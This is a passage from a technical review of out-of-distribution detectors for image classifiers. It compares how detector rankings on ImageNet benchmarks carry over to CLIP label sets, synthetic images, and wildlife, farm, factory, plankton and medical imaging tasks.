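De la Jara and colleagues also repeated the tests with two newer vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. They compared five detectors, leaving out Mahalanobis and NegLabel, and counted six styles of drawing and photograph as one label set, for a total of 13. The best detector changed with the model on seven of the 13 label sets. Most of the differences are larger than chance would produce, but many are small. On five of those seven label sets, the detector that was best on CLIP has an FPR95 at most 6.5 points higher than the best detector's on either newer model. The exceptions are a texture dataset,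 where the gap is 17.5 points on SigLIP2, and Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, where it is 20.1 points on PE-Core. Changing the label set can have a much larger effect. On CLIP, MCM beats the maximum logit by 14 points on ImageNet but trails it by 21 on birds.

### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by separating two properties of an image's match with the class names. With sₖ for the similarity between the image and the name of class k, they are:

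- Level: maxₖ sₖ
- Sharpness: maxₖ sₖ − the average of all sₖ

The maximum logit is the level. MCM depends only on sharpness and, like MSP, is unaffected by the level. In this audit, its temperature τ is much larger than the differences between similarities, so exp(sₖ/τ) is close to 1 + sₖ/τ. With K classes, the softmax probability of the top class is approximately 1/K + sharpness/(Kτ). Because K and τ are fixed, ranking images by MCM is almost the same as ranking them by sharpness. On the main benchmarks, swapping one for the other changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points.

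The energy score is approximately log K plus the average similarity, so it mostly reflects how well the image matches the whole list of names. The maximum logit has the opposite weakness to MCM. Suppose two images each have a similarity of 0.30 to their best-matching class name, but one averages 0.18 over the whole list and the other 0.27. The maximum logit gives them the same score, although their sharpness is 0.12 and 0.03 respectively.

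Label sets differ in which property is informative:

- ImageNet's list covers so many subjects that a known-class photograph usually matches one name clearly better than the rest, while a far outlier matches none of them clearly. Sharpness works better here.
- In a list of 200 birds, a photograph of anything else matches every name weakly. Level separates the two groups almost perfectly, and the maximum logit accepts 2% of outliers compared with MCM's 23%.
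- Satellite images and line drawings look so unlike the photographs behind CLIP's idea of each word that even known-class images match no name clearly. Sharpness is then nearly useless, and MCM accepts 97% to 98% of the outliers.

The number of classes also affects how detectors compare. When De la Jara and colleagues used random subsets of ImageNet's classes, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM as the subsets got larger. An operator who keeps adding classes to a product could therefore end up with the wrong detector, even if the model and camera stay the same.

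NegLabel also relies on a list of words for things outside the known classes. It is 13.1 points better than MCM on ImageNet, but 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on MNIST. The method is meant to choose words that suit the operator's classes, but the lists it chose for other label sets shared 89.5% to 93.0% of their words with the ImageNet list. Words for things outside ImageNet's classes are apparently a poor description of what falls outside a set of digits.

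### Combining the scores

If each score discards something useful, an operator could keep several. De la Jara and colleagues built a wrapper for existing detectors, the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG), which works in three steps:

1. It records the original detector's score, the level and the sharpness for 1,000 unlabelled known-class images. Level and sharpness here also include information from parts of the image.
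2. It converts each of a new image's three scores to a percentile among those 1,000 images.
3. It uses the lowest of the three percentiles as the final score.

An image with percentiles of 80, 70 and 2 gets a score of 2, so one unusual value is enough for rejection. In one example, a street scene matched "truck" much better than any other class but was rejected because the match was unusually weak.

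On five label sets with their standard outliers, CEG cut the average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% for MCM and from 38.1% to 28.8% for GL-MCM. All nine detectors tested improved. Among the five that need no outside word list, the gap between best and worst shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3, so the choice of starting detector mattered much less. Replacing the level and sharpness scores with random noise raised MCM's average to 54.1%, which suggests that the gain comes from the information in those scores and not from having more ways to reject an image.

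MNIST makes up a third of that average. On ImageNet, the gains are smaller for detectors that already performed well there. NegLabel's FPR95 improved only from 46.2% to 46.0%, and its AUROC worsened by 0.9 points. De la Jara and colleagues also developed the method on smaller samples of the same five tasks.

The results on other models are mixed. Across three detectors, nine versions of the three models and five label sets, CEG made 55 of 135 results worse, by up to 16 points. Taking the minimum causes these losses, because a score that is mostly noise for a given label set can still reject images. A milder version, which gives the original score two thirds of the weight, improved 110 of the 135 results and worsened none by more than about one point. Its average gain was only 1.5 points, and its developers chose the weight after seeing where the first version failed. It still looks like the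 safer default for an operator who has no outliers for testing.

### Benchmark winners and deployment winners

De la Jara and colleagues conclude that the method that scores best on a benchmark is not necessarily the best one to deploy, but their evidence comes only from more benchmarks. No operator chose these label sets for a product, and some would be poor choices. NegLabel falls furthest behind MCM on MNIST, where CLIP labels only 38% of the digits correctly and so should not be deployed.

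Most of the label sets also use the outliers meant for ImageNet, whatever their known classes. De la Jara and colleagues acknowledge that these outliers can include known classes. For example, the sketches and other drawings come from a dataset with a flower class, and the outliers include iNaturalist plants. Some of the high FPR95 values on drawings may therefore result from label errors. This weakens the claim that every detector exceeds 80% on at least one label set, because the maximum logit does so only on drawings. The claim still holds for five of the seven detectors if we count only the five label sets with their own standard outliers.

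NegLabel, by contrast, is the best of the seven on ImageNet and also has the lowest worst case and the second-lowest average, 36.5% compared with 55.8% for MCM. An operator who chose it for its ImageNet result would have made one of the best available choices. However, NegLabel beats MCM only on the label sets that use ImageNet's outliers (all 14 of them) and loses on all three that use others. Its success may come from word lists that suit ImageNet's outliers, and the audit cannot separate this from an ability to handle new label sets.

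The audit therefore shows that a ranking does not always carry over, but it does not estimate how often an operator would be misled. Its explanation in terms of level and sharpness is more useful in practice, because an operator can partly check it beforehand. If known-class images do not clearly match any class name, that is a warning against using MCM, and an operator can check for this without outliers.

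### Plain black images

Using a different type of outlier can also change a ranking, even when the new outliers look very easy to detect. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues released NINCO along with 17 synthetic tests, each with 400 artificial images such as plain colours and noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the FPR95 threshold. The table gives the percentage accepted in three of the tests.

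| Classifier | Detector | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 |

ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis all do well on photographs, but each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. Relative Mahalanobis was among the most consistent detectors on NINCO. Mahalanobis on the pretrained ConvNeXt also had a good average there, but that combination accepts every black image, which a camera with a covered lens or a broken sensor could produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that scores based on the angle between features and class means were much more robust, failing several tests on only seven of the 26 classifiers. MSP passes all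 the tests in the table, but on a ConvNeXt without pretraining it accepted 60.5% of the images in another test.

Krumpl and colleagues saw similar instability on digits, clothing and synthetic images, where results often varied more between their 56 networks than they did on near outliers. They suspect that the last layer has discarded much of the simple visual information that distinguishes such images from photographs. GRAM, which also uses earlier layers, stayed reliable on these images.

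Averages can hide this kind of failure. If a detector accepted every black image but only 10% of the images in each of 19 other sets, its average FPR95 would be 14.5%, which looks acceptable. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately. Operators can generate these images in minutes, and a simple check for frames with almost no variation between pixels would stop the plain ones before they reach the classifier.

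## Tests on wildlife, satellite, farm, factory and medical images

An application usually has a different network and list of classes than the benchmark, and either difference can change how the detectors rank. Its images also come from different cameras and include different outliers, such as an empty frame from a camera trap or a glass shard among almonds. Several studies, most of them from 2025 and 2026, test detectors on images like these.

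### Camera traps and satellite images

Noda and colleagues built three tests, each closer to practice than the last. For ImageNet-X, they sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 558 groups by their parent category in WordNet, then divided each group between known classes and outliers, so that the dalmatian, for example, is a known class and the Great Pyrenees is an outlier. ImageNet-FS-X adds newer photographs, artistic renditions and corrupted images to both the known classes and the outliers, so that recognizing a picture as a drawing doesn't help a detector identify outliers.

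The third test, Wilds-FS-X, uses field images. Its camera-trap part has 91 known animal classes, and its outliers are 90 other species and empty frames. Many images come from camera locations that are not in the training data. The satellite part splits 62 kinds of building and land use evenly between known classes and outliers, and includes images from years that are not in the training data.

The table gives the AUROC of nine CLIP-based detectors. The standard outliers are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, only two of which are among the four usual sets. The hard outliers are SSB-hard and NINCO. EOE and CLIPN, like NegLabel, add descriptions of things outside the known classes. The last four detectors learn the wording of their text prompts from labelled images, using one per class for IDPrompt and 16 per class for the others.

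| Detector | Standard | Hard | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Camera traps | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 94.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| CLIPN | 93.8 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| EOE | 93.1 | 67.9 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 62.7 | 55.5 |
| GL-MCM | 92.1 | 67.4 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 52.9 |
| MCM | 90.5 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| LoCoOp | 93.5 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 |
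| NegPrompt | 92.7 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| CoOp | 92.4 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| IDPrompt | 90.4 | 60.4 | 67.4 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 51.4 |
| Rank correlation with standard | – | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

NegLabel's score falls from 94.8% on the standard outliers to 78.7% on camera traps and 53.7% on satellite images, where no detector does much better than chance. Changes in appearance explain only part of the drop. Adding them to ImageNet-X lowered each detector's score by about four to seven points and left the ranking largely the same, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two tests.

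The classifiers also did badly on these images. Without example images, CLIP labelled only 7.6% of the known animals correctly at familiar camera locations and 14.7% at new ones. Even with a perfect outlier detector, about 85% of the accepted images from new locations would have wrong labels. LoCoOp's learned prompts raised accuracy at new locations to 43.1%, but its detection AUROC was 13 points lower than NegLabel's. An operator who compared the two methods by AUROC alone would choose NegLabel, whose classifier makes far more mistakes.

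### What nine detectors can show

The last row of the table uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of detectors and d is the difference between a detector's two ranks. For camera traps, the squared differences add up to 106, so the correlation is 1 − 636/720, or 0.12.

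With only nine detectors, the correlations are rough estimates. An approximate 95% interval around 0.12 runs from −0.6 to 0.7, and leaving out NegLabel changes the value to −0.26. The detectors are also not independent. For example, GL-MCM extends MCM. Only the correlation with the hard outliers is clearly above zero. The satellite figure of 0.47 also means little, because the scores of the ranked detectors all lie within about five points of one another.

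Part of the problem is the standard ranking, whose nine results span only 4.5 points, so small differences determine the order. These data cannot establish that the standard ranking has no predictive value for field images, but they include examples of how it can mislead. NegPrompt comes fifth on the standard outliers, first on ImageNet-X and last on camera traps. NegLabel comes first on both the standard outliers and camera traps but eighth on ImageNet-X, so a wildlife operator who picked it for its standard ranking would have got the best result on camera traps by luck.

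### Apple leaves

Some gains carry over to a narrower task. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The test outliers were flowers, cars and the Textures images. Outlier exposure, energy fine-tuning and the extra outlier class used the same 1,600 training outliers from ImageNet-O. WOODS mixed those images with unlabelled leaves. The table gives FPR95 and the classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights all five classes equally.

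| Method | Flowers | Cars | Textures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 93.4 |
| Energy, no retraining | 99.6 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 93.4 |
| Separate yes/no output per class | 74.5 | 90.4 | 66.0 | 94.2 |
| WOODS | 84.7 | 85.8 | 59.7 | 91.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 84.7 | 55.1 | 27.6 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 21.2 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 92.3 |
| Extra outlier class | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.4 |

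Replacing MSP with the energy score barely helps here, although it lowers average FPR95 by 8.5 points on the four outlier sets with a ResNet-50. Energy fine-tuning, however, cuts FPR95 on flowers to 21.2% and lowers accuracy by about one point. Its large advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore also holds on orchard photographs.

Shah treats the extra outlier class as an upper bound because an operator rarely has labelled outliers from the start. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also marked as outliers, so the comparison seems fair. The result may be near-perfect partly because apple leaves look so alike that almost any other photographs can teach the network to tell them from other images. ImageNet-O also comes from ImageNet-21K, which includes many plants, so some of the training outliers may have been flowers.

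The outliers include no leaves from other crops and no apple leaves with unfamiliar diseases, which are the hardest cases for a farmer. The study uses only one network. It also does not state which images count as positive, so an FPR95 of 100% could mean that the detector accepts every flower or that it rejects every leaf. The AUROC for MSP on flowers is 41.5% in the results table but 58% in the text, and at either value MSP is nearly useless for detecting flowers.

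The trained network's features contained more information than its softmax output. Without retraining, the distance to the five nearest training images in feature space separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81%. Energy fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 98%, so it changed the features as well as the score.

Training was less predictable than it looks from the results. WOODS adjusts the weights of its penalty terms as it learns, and in early runs one weight grew until its penalty outweighed the rest of the loss and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap the weight, which the original method doesn't do.

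### Food on a sorting line

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents 3.1 million images from a prototype of an industrial sorting machine. A camera photographs each object as it falls past a blue light. The 444 classes include 387 kinds of food, from almonds to 12 varieties of wheat, and 57 kinds of other material. The team recorded one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs. People outside the recording team inspected 63,936 images and found unexpected objects in 25, so contamination is far less of a concern than in Places.

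The tests use classifiers trained on four groups of food, each with between seven and 324 classes. Near outliers are other foods, and far outliers are materials such as glass and stones. A third set of outliers consists of web photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures. The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% or 99% of the known food, averaged over the four groups and two networks. OpenMax estimates a probability for an additional "unknown" class.

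| Detector | Other foods, 95% | Other foods, 99% | Non-food, 95% | Non-food, 99% | Web photographs, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7 | 54.6 | 19.8 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8 | 65.5 | 33.6 | 57.9 | 18.9 |
| OpenMax | 44.1 | 80.2 | 36.4 | 80.3 | 20.1 |
| ViM | 45.4 | 66.8 | 32.4 | 56.6 | 15.9 |
| Energy | 59.8 | 78.7 | 48.6 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| ReAct | 60.5 | 80.1 | 47.7 | 71.6 | 49.0 |
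| SCALE | 60.9 | 80.7 | 46.6 | 70.2 | 52.7 |
| MSP | 68.8 | 87.8 | 60.7 | 82.5 | 57.2 |

GRAM accepts almost none of the web photographs but a fifth of the non-food items that could fall through the machine. Few people would mistake a cigarette butt or a wood pellet for an almond, but in one almond test with a ResNet-18, GRAM accepted 57.6% of the cigarette butts and 90.6% of the wood pellets.

Throwing away 5% of its good food is too wasteful for a factory, so Krumpl and colleagues recommend also reporting results at a threshold that keeps 99% of it. Suppose a million almonds and 1,000 pieces of foreign material pass through the machine, and GRAM performs at its average level for non-food items. The 95% threshold discards 50,000 almonds and lets through about 198 foreign pieces. The 99% threshold discards 10,000 almonds but lets through about 369 foreign pieces. The stricter requirement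 can also reverse a ranking. OpenMax detects other foods slightly better than ViM at 95% but does more than 13 points worse at 99%.

SCALE and ReAct, which lead on ImageNet, are far behind GRAM, ViM and nearest neighbours here. The activation pattern that ReAct relies on mostly disappears in the factory data. The classes also form tighter clusters than in ImageNet, which suits detectors that measure distances. In the task with 324 foods, the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them was 3.67, compared with 1.31 for ImageNet.

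The number of classes also seems to affect the results. In the 324-class task, ReAct and ASH began to overtake ViM, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours. Overall detection improved as classes were added, whereas Huang and Li found that it worsened with larger subsets of ImageNet.

Changing the network's initial weights had a larger effect than many changes of detector. With a small ConvNeXt trained only on almonds, ViM accepted 84.1% of other foods, compared with 30.7% when training started from ImageNet weights. GRAM's rate hardly changed, going from 35.0% to 36.7%.

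General vision-language models did poorly. CLIP identified the seven almond classes correctly in 20.3% of cases, or 34.7% after the researchers rewrote the class descriptions, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 95.5%. MCM's AUROC on web photographs was 22.9%, so it usually scored them as more familiar than the almonds. This makes sense for a model that learned from web photographs and was probably trained on few images from a sorting line.

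### Plankton and bubbles

Underwater cameras that count plankton also record bubbles, fragments and species they are not meant to count. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) divided 92 categories of images from Daya Bay in China into 54 known classes, 26 similar kinds of plankton, and 12 kinds of bubble, particle and other clutter. The known classes include jellyfish, which can clog the cooling intakes of a nuclear power plant. A final group of outliers came from seven standard image collections, including Textures and Places. The table shows the percentage of outliers accepted when 95% of known plankton are accepted.

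| Detector | Standard collections | Bubbles and particles | Similar plankton |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.0 | 13.8 | 23.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.0 | 21.4 | 44.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10.1 | 28.4 | 32.9 |
| Energy | 36.5 | 57.4 | 23.6 |
| MSP | 47.4 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| ASH | 73.2 | 40.6 | 38.2 |

Mahalanobis and ViM both reject nearly everything from the standard collections, but ViM accepts about half as many of the similar plankton as Mahalanobis does. MSP and ASH do worst on the outliers that were expected to be easiest. Shah likewise found that cars could be as difficult as flowers for a leaf classifier, even though cars look less like leaves to a person.

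Han and colleagues note that clutter makes up the vast majority of real plankton images. If a camera recorded 1,000 known plankton and 9,000 bubbles, ViM, the best of the 22 detectors on bubbles, would accept 950 plankton and about 1,244 bubbles. More than half of the accepted images would still be bubbles.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Han and colleagues trained nine networks and report each detector on the one where it performed best. They chose that network using the test outliers, separately for similar plankton and for the other two groups. An operator has to choose one network before seeing the outliers.

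### Tissue, surgery and brain scans

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on classifiers for three medical tasks. The first identifies dividing cells in tissue images, the second recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The near outliers include other types of cancer, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. The table gives AUROC on near outliers.

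| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
| SCALE | 55.7 | 39.0 | 84.3 | 59.7 |
| ASH | 56.0 | 40.2 | 76.5 | 57.6 |
| MSP | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

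Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the winning method's lead is misleading. The method uses early layers, which respond to colour and edges, and most of the outlier sets differ from the training images in equipment or staining as well as in content. It almost perfectly separated one set of tissue images that differed from the training images in species, scanner and institution. It performed much worse on another set, which came from the same scanner and institution as the training images but showed a different type of cancer. The method also needs examples of outliers to set the weight of each layer.

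A hospital may still want to know when a scanner has changed. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detectors should flag the resulting images because medical training data are often too limited for a model to generalise well. But a detector that reacts mainly to the scanner does little to catch an unfamiliar disease in an image from a familiar scanner.

The surgery results show how MSP and energy can do worse than chance. When the classifier labelled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for images from the known operations and 94% for images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. The robotic instruments mostly fall near the grasper class in the network's features, so the usual assumption that outliers get lower confidence fails.

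Pathology adds the problem of scale, since a single slide can have billions of pixels and contain healthy tissue, fat and tumour together. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, use vision-language models trained on pathology images. Their detector, ZIO, works in three steps:

1. It turns the names of each known disease into a text vector and one example slide into an image vector.
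2. It averages the two into a single reference vector for the disease.
3. It scores a new slide by its similarity to the closest reference vector.

For models that process a slide in small patches, ZIO keeps only the ten patches that best match the disease. On more than 14,700 slides from five sources, it did better than 40 existing detectors and than text or images alone. Text can evidently help when used with a model specialized for the field, whereas CLIP failed on almonds.

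The comparison may still favour ZIO, because the 40 other detectors all relied on a classifier that may be weak, which would worsen their results. Kahya and colleagues trained this classifier, a ResNet-18 network designed for images, on the single vector that represents each slide. They acknowledge that pathologists' software normally uses simpler classifiers at this stage, but they chose ResNet-18 because most of the detectors were designed for it.

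### How well the ImageNet ranking carries over

Nine detectors appear in the factory, plankton and medical studies and in the ImageNet far-outlier results of Zhang and colleagues: MSP, maximum logit, energy, ReAct, SHE, ViM, nearest neighbours and the two versions of Mahalanobis. Their AUROC rankings in these studies correlate as follows.

| Application test | Rank correlation with ImageNet far outliers |
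|---|---|
| Factory, other foods | 0.08 |
| Factory, non-food | 0.18 |
| Plankton, similar species | 0.20 |
| Plankton, bubbles and particles | −0.15 |
| Medical, near outliers | 0.15 |

Each value is as uncertain as those for the CLIP-based detectors, and the five are not independent because they compare the same nine methods. Still, at least some of the values should be high if operators could rely on the ranking. ReAct ranks first of the nine on ImageNet but between fourth and seventh in the applications. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector ranks last on ImageNet but second on medical images and bubbles.

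ViM is the exception, ranking second on ImageNet and first in all five application tests. That makes it a sensible candidate for narrow tasks with uniform images, but it would still need testing for weaknesses found in other tests, such as accepting plain white images and rejecting most correct predictions on corrupted photographs.

The standard outliers are more informative when the classifier comes from the application. In the factory study, the ranking of 22 detectors on web photographs has a correlation of 0.79 with their ranking on other foods and 0.81 with their ranking on non-food items. Four weak detectors finish last in all three tests, and without them the correlations fall to 0.61 and 0.66. In the plankton study, the ranking on standard collections has a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking on bubbles but only 0.37 with the ranking on similar species. Operators can therefore learn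 something about how detectors will rank, especially on clutter, by running the public outlier sets through their own classifier, which is much more useful than copying the ranking from an ImageNet paper.

### Wrong diagnoses among known diseases

Most images in a clinic show conditions that the classifier was trained to recognize, and it will mislabel some of these images. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker compared nine ways of finding these errors on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The methods included averages over several networks, distances between features, and ConfidNet.

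None of the other methods consistently beat softmax confidence. Repeating most of the comparison with two other network designs gave the same result. Averaging several networks improved accuracy but did not consistently make the remaining errors easier to find. One distance-based score did well on some datasets and badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features.

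Softmax confidence was useful for detecting errors, with a failure AUROC above 75% on every dataset. But at a threshold that sent 20% of correct predictions for review, it still missed many errors on most datasets. The broader tests by Jaeger and colleagues and the 2026 work of Shin and Kim did not change this conclusion much.

In these findings, softmax confidence is hard to beat at catching wrong diagnoses of known diseases, but in the results of Gutbrod and colleagues it barely exceeds chance on outliers in the three medical tasks. The two studies used different datasets, so the comparison is only approximate, but it favours a hospital using a feature-based score alongside softmax confidence rather than in place of it.

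### Recorded images and live use

All of these studies use recorded images, and none compares errors or incidents in a working system before and after an operator adds a detector. The factory study comes closest to real conditions because its prototype is almost identical to machines in operation, but the researchers fed it one class at a time and tested the detectors afterwards.

Bernhardt and colleagues mention medical triage systems that handle only confident cases and refer the rest to a doctor. One of their two examples, for breast screening, is an analysis of past cases. Such an analysis can estimate how many errors a threshold would have caught, but not how doctors would respond to the referrals or whether they would have time for them.

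Tests on recorded images also have a fixed share of outliers. Outliers make up 64% of the images in Noda and colleagues' camera-trap test, but a survey team would have to measure the share at its own sites.
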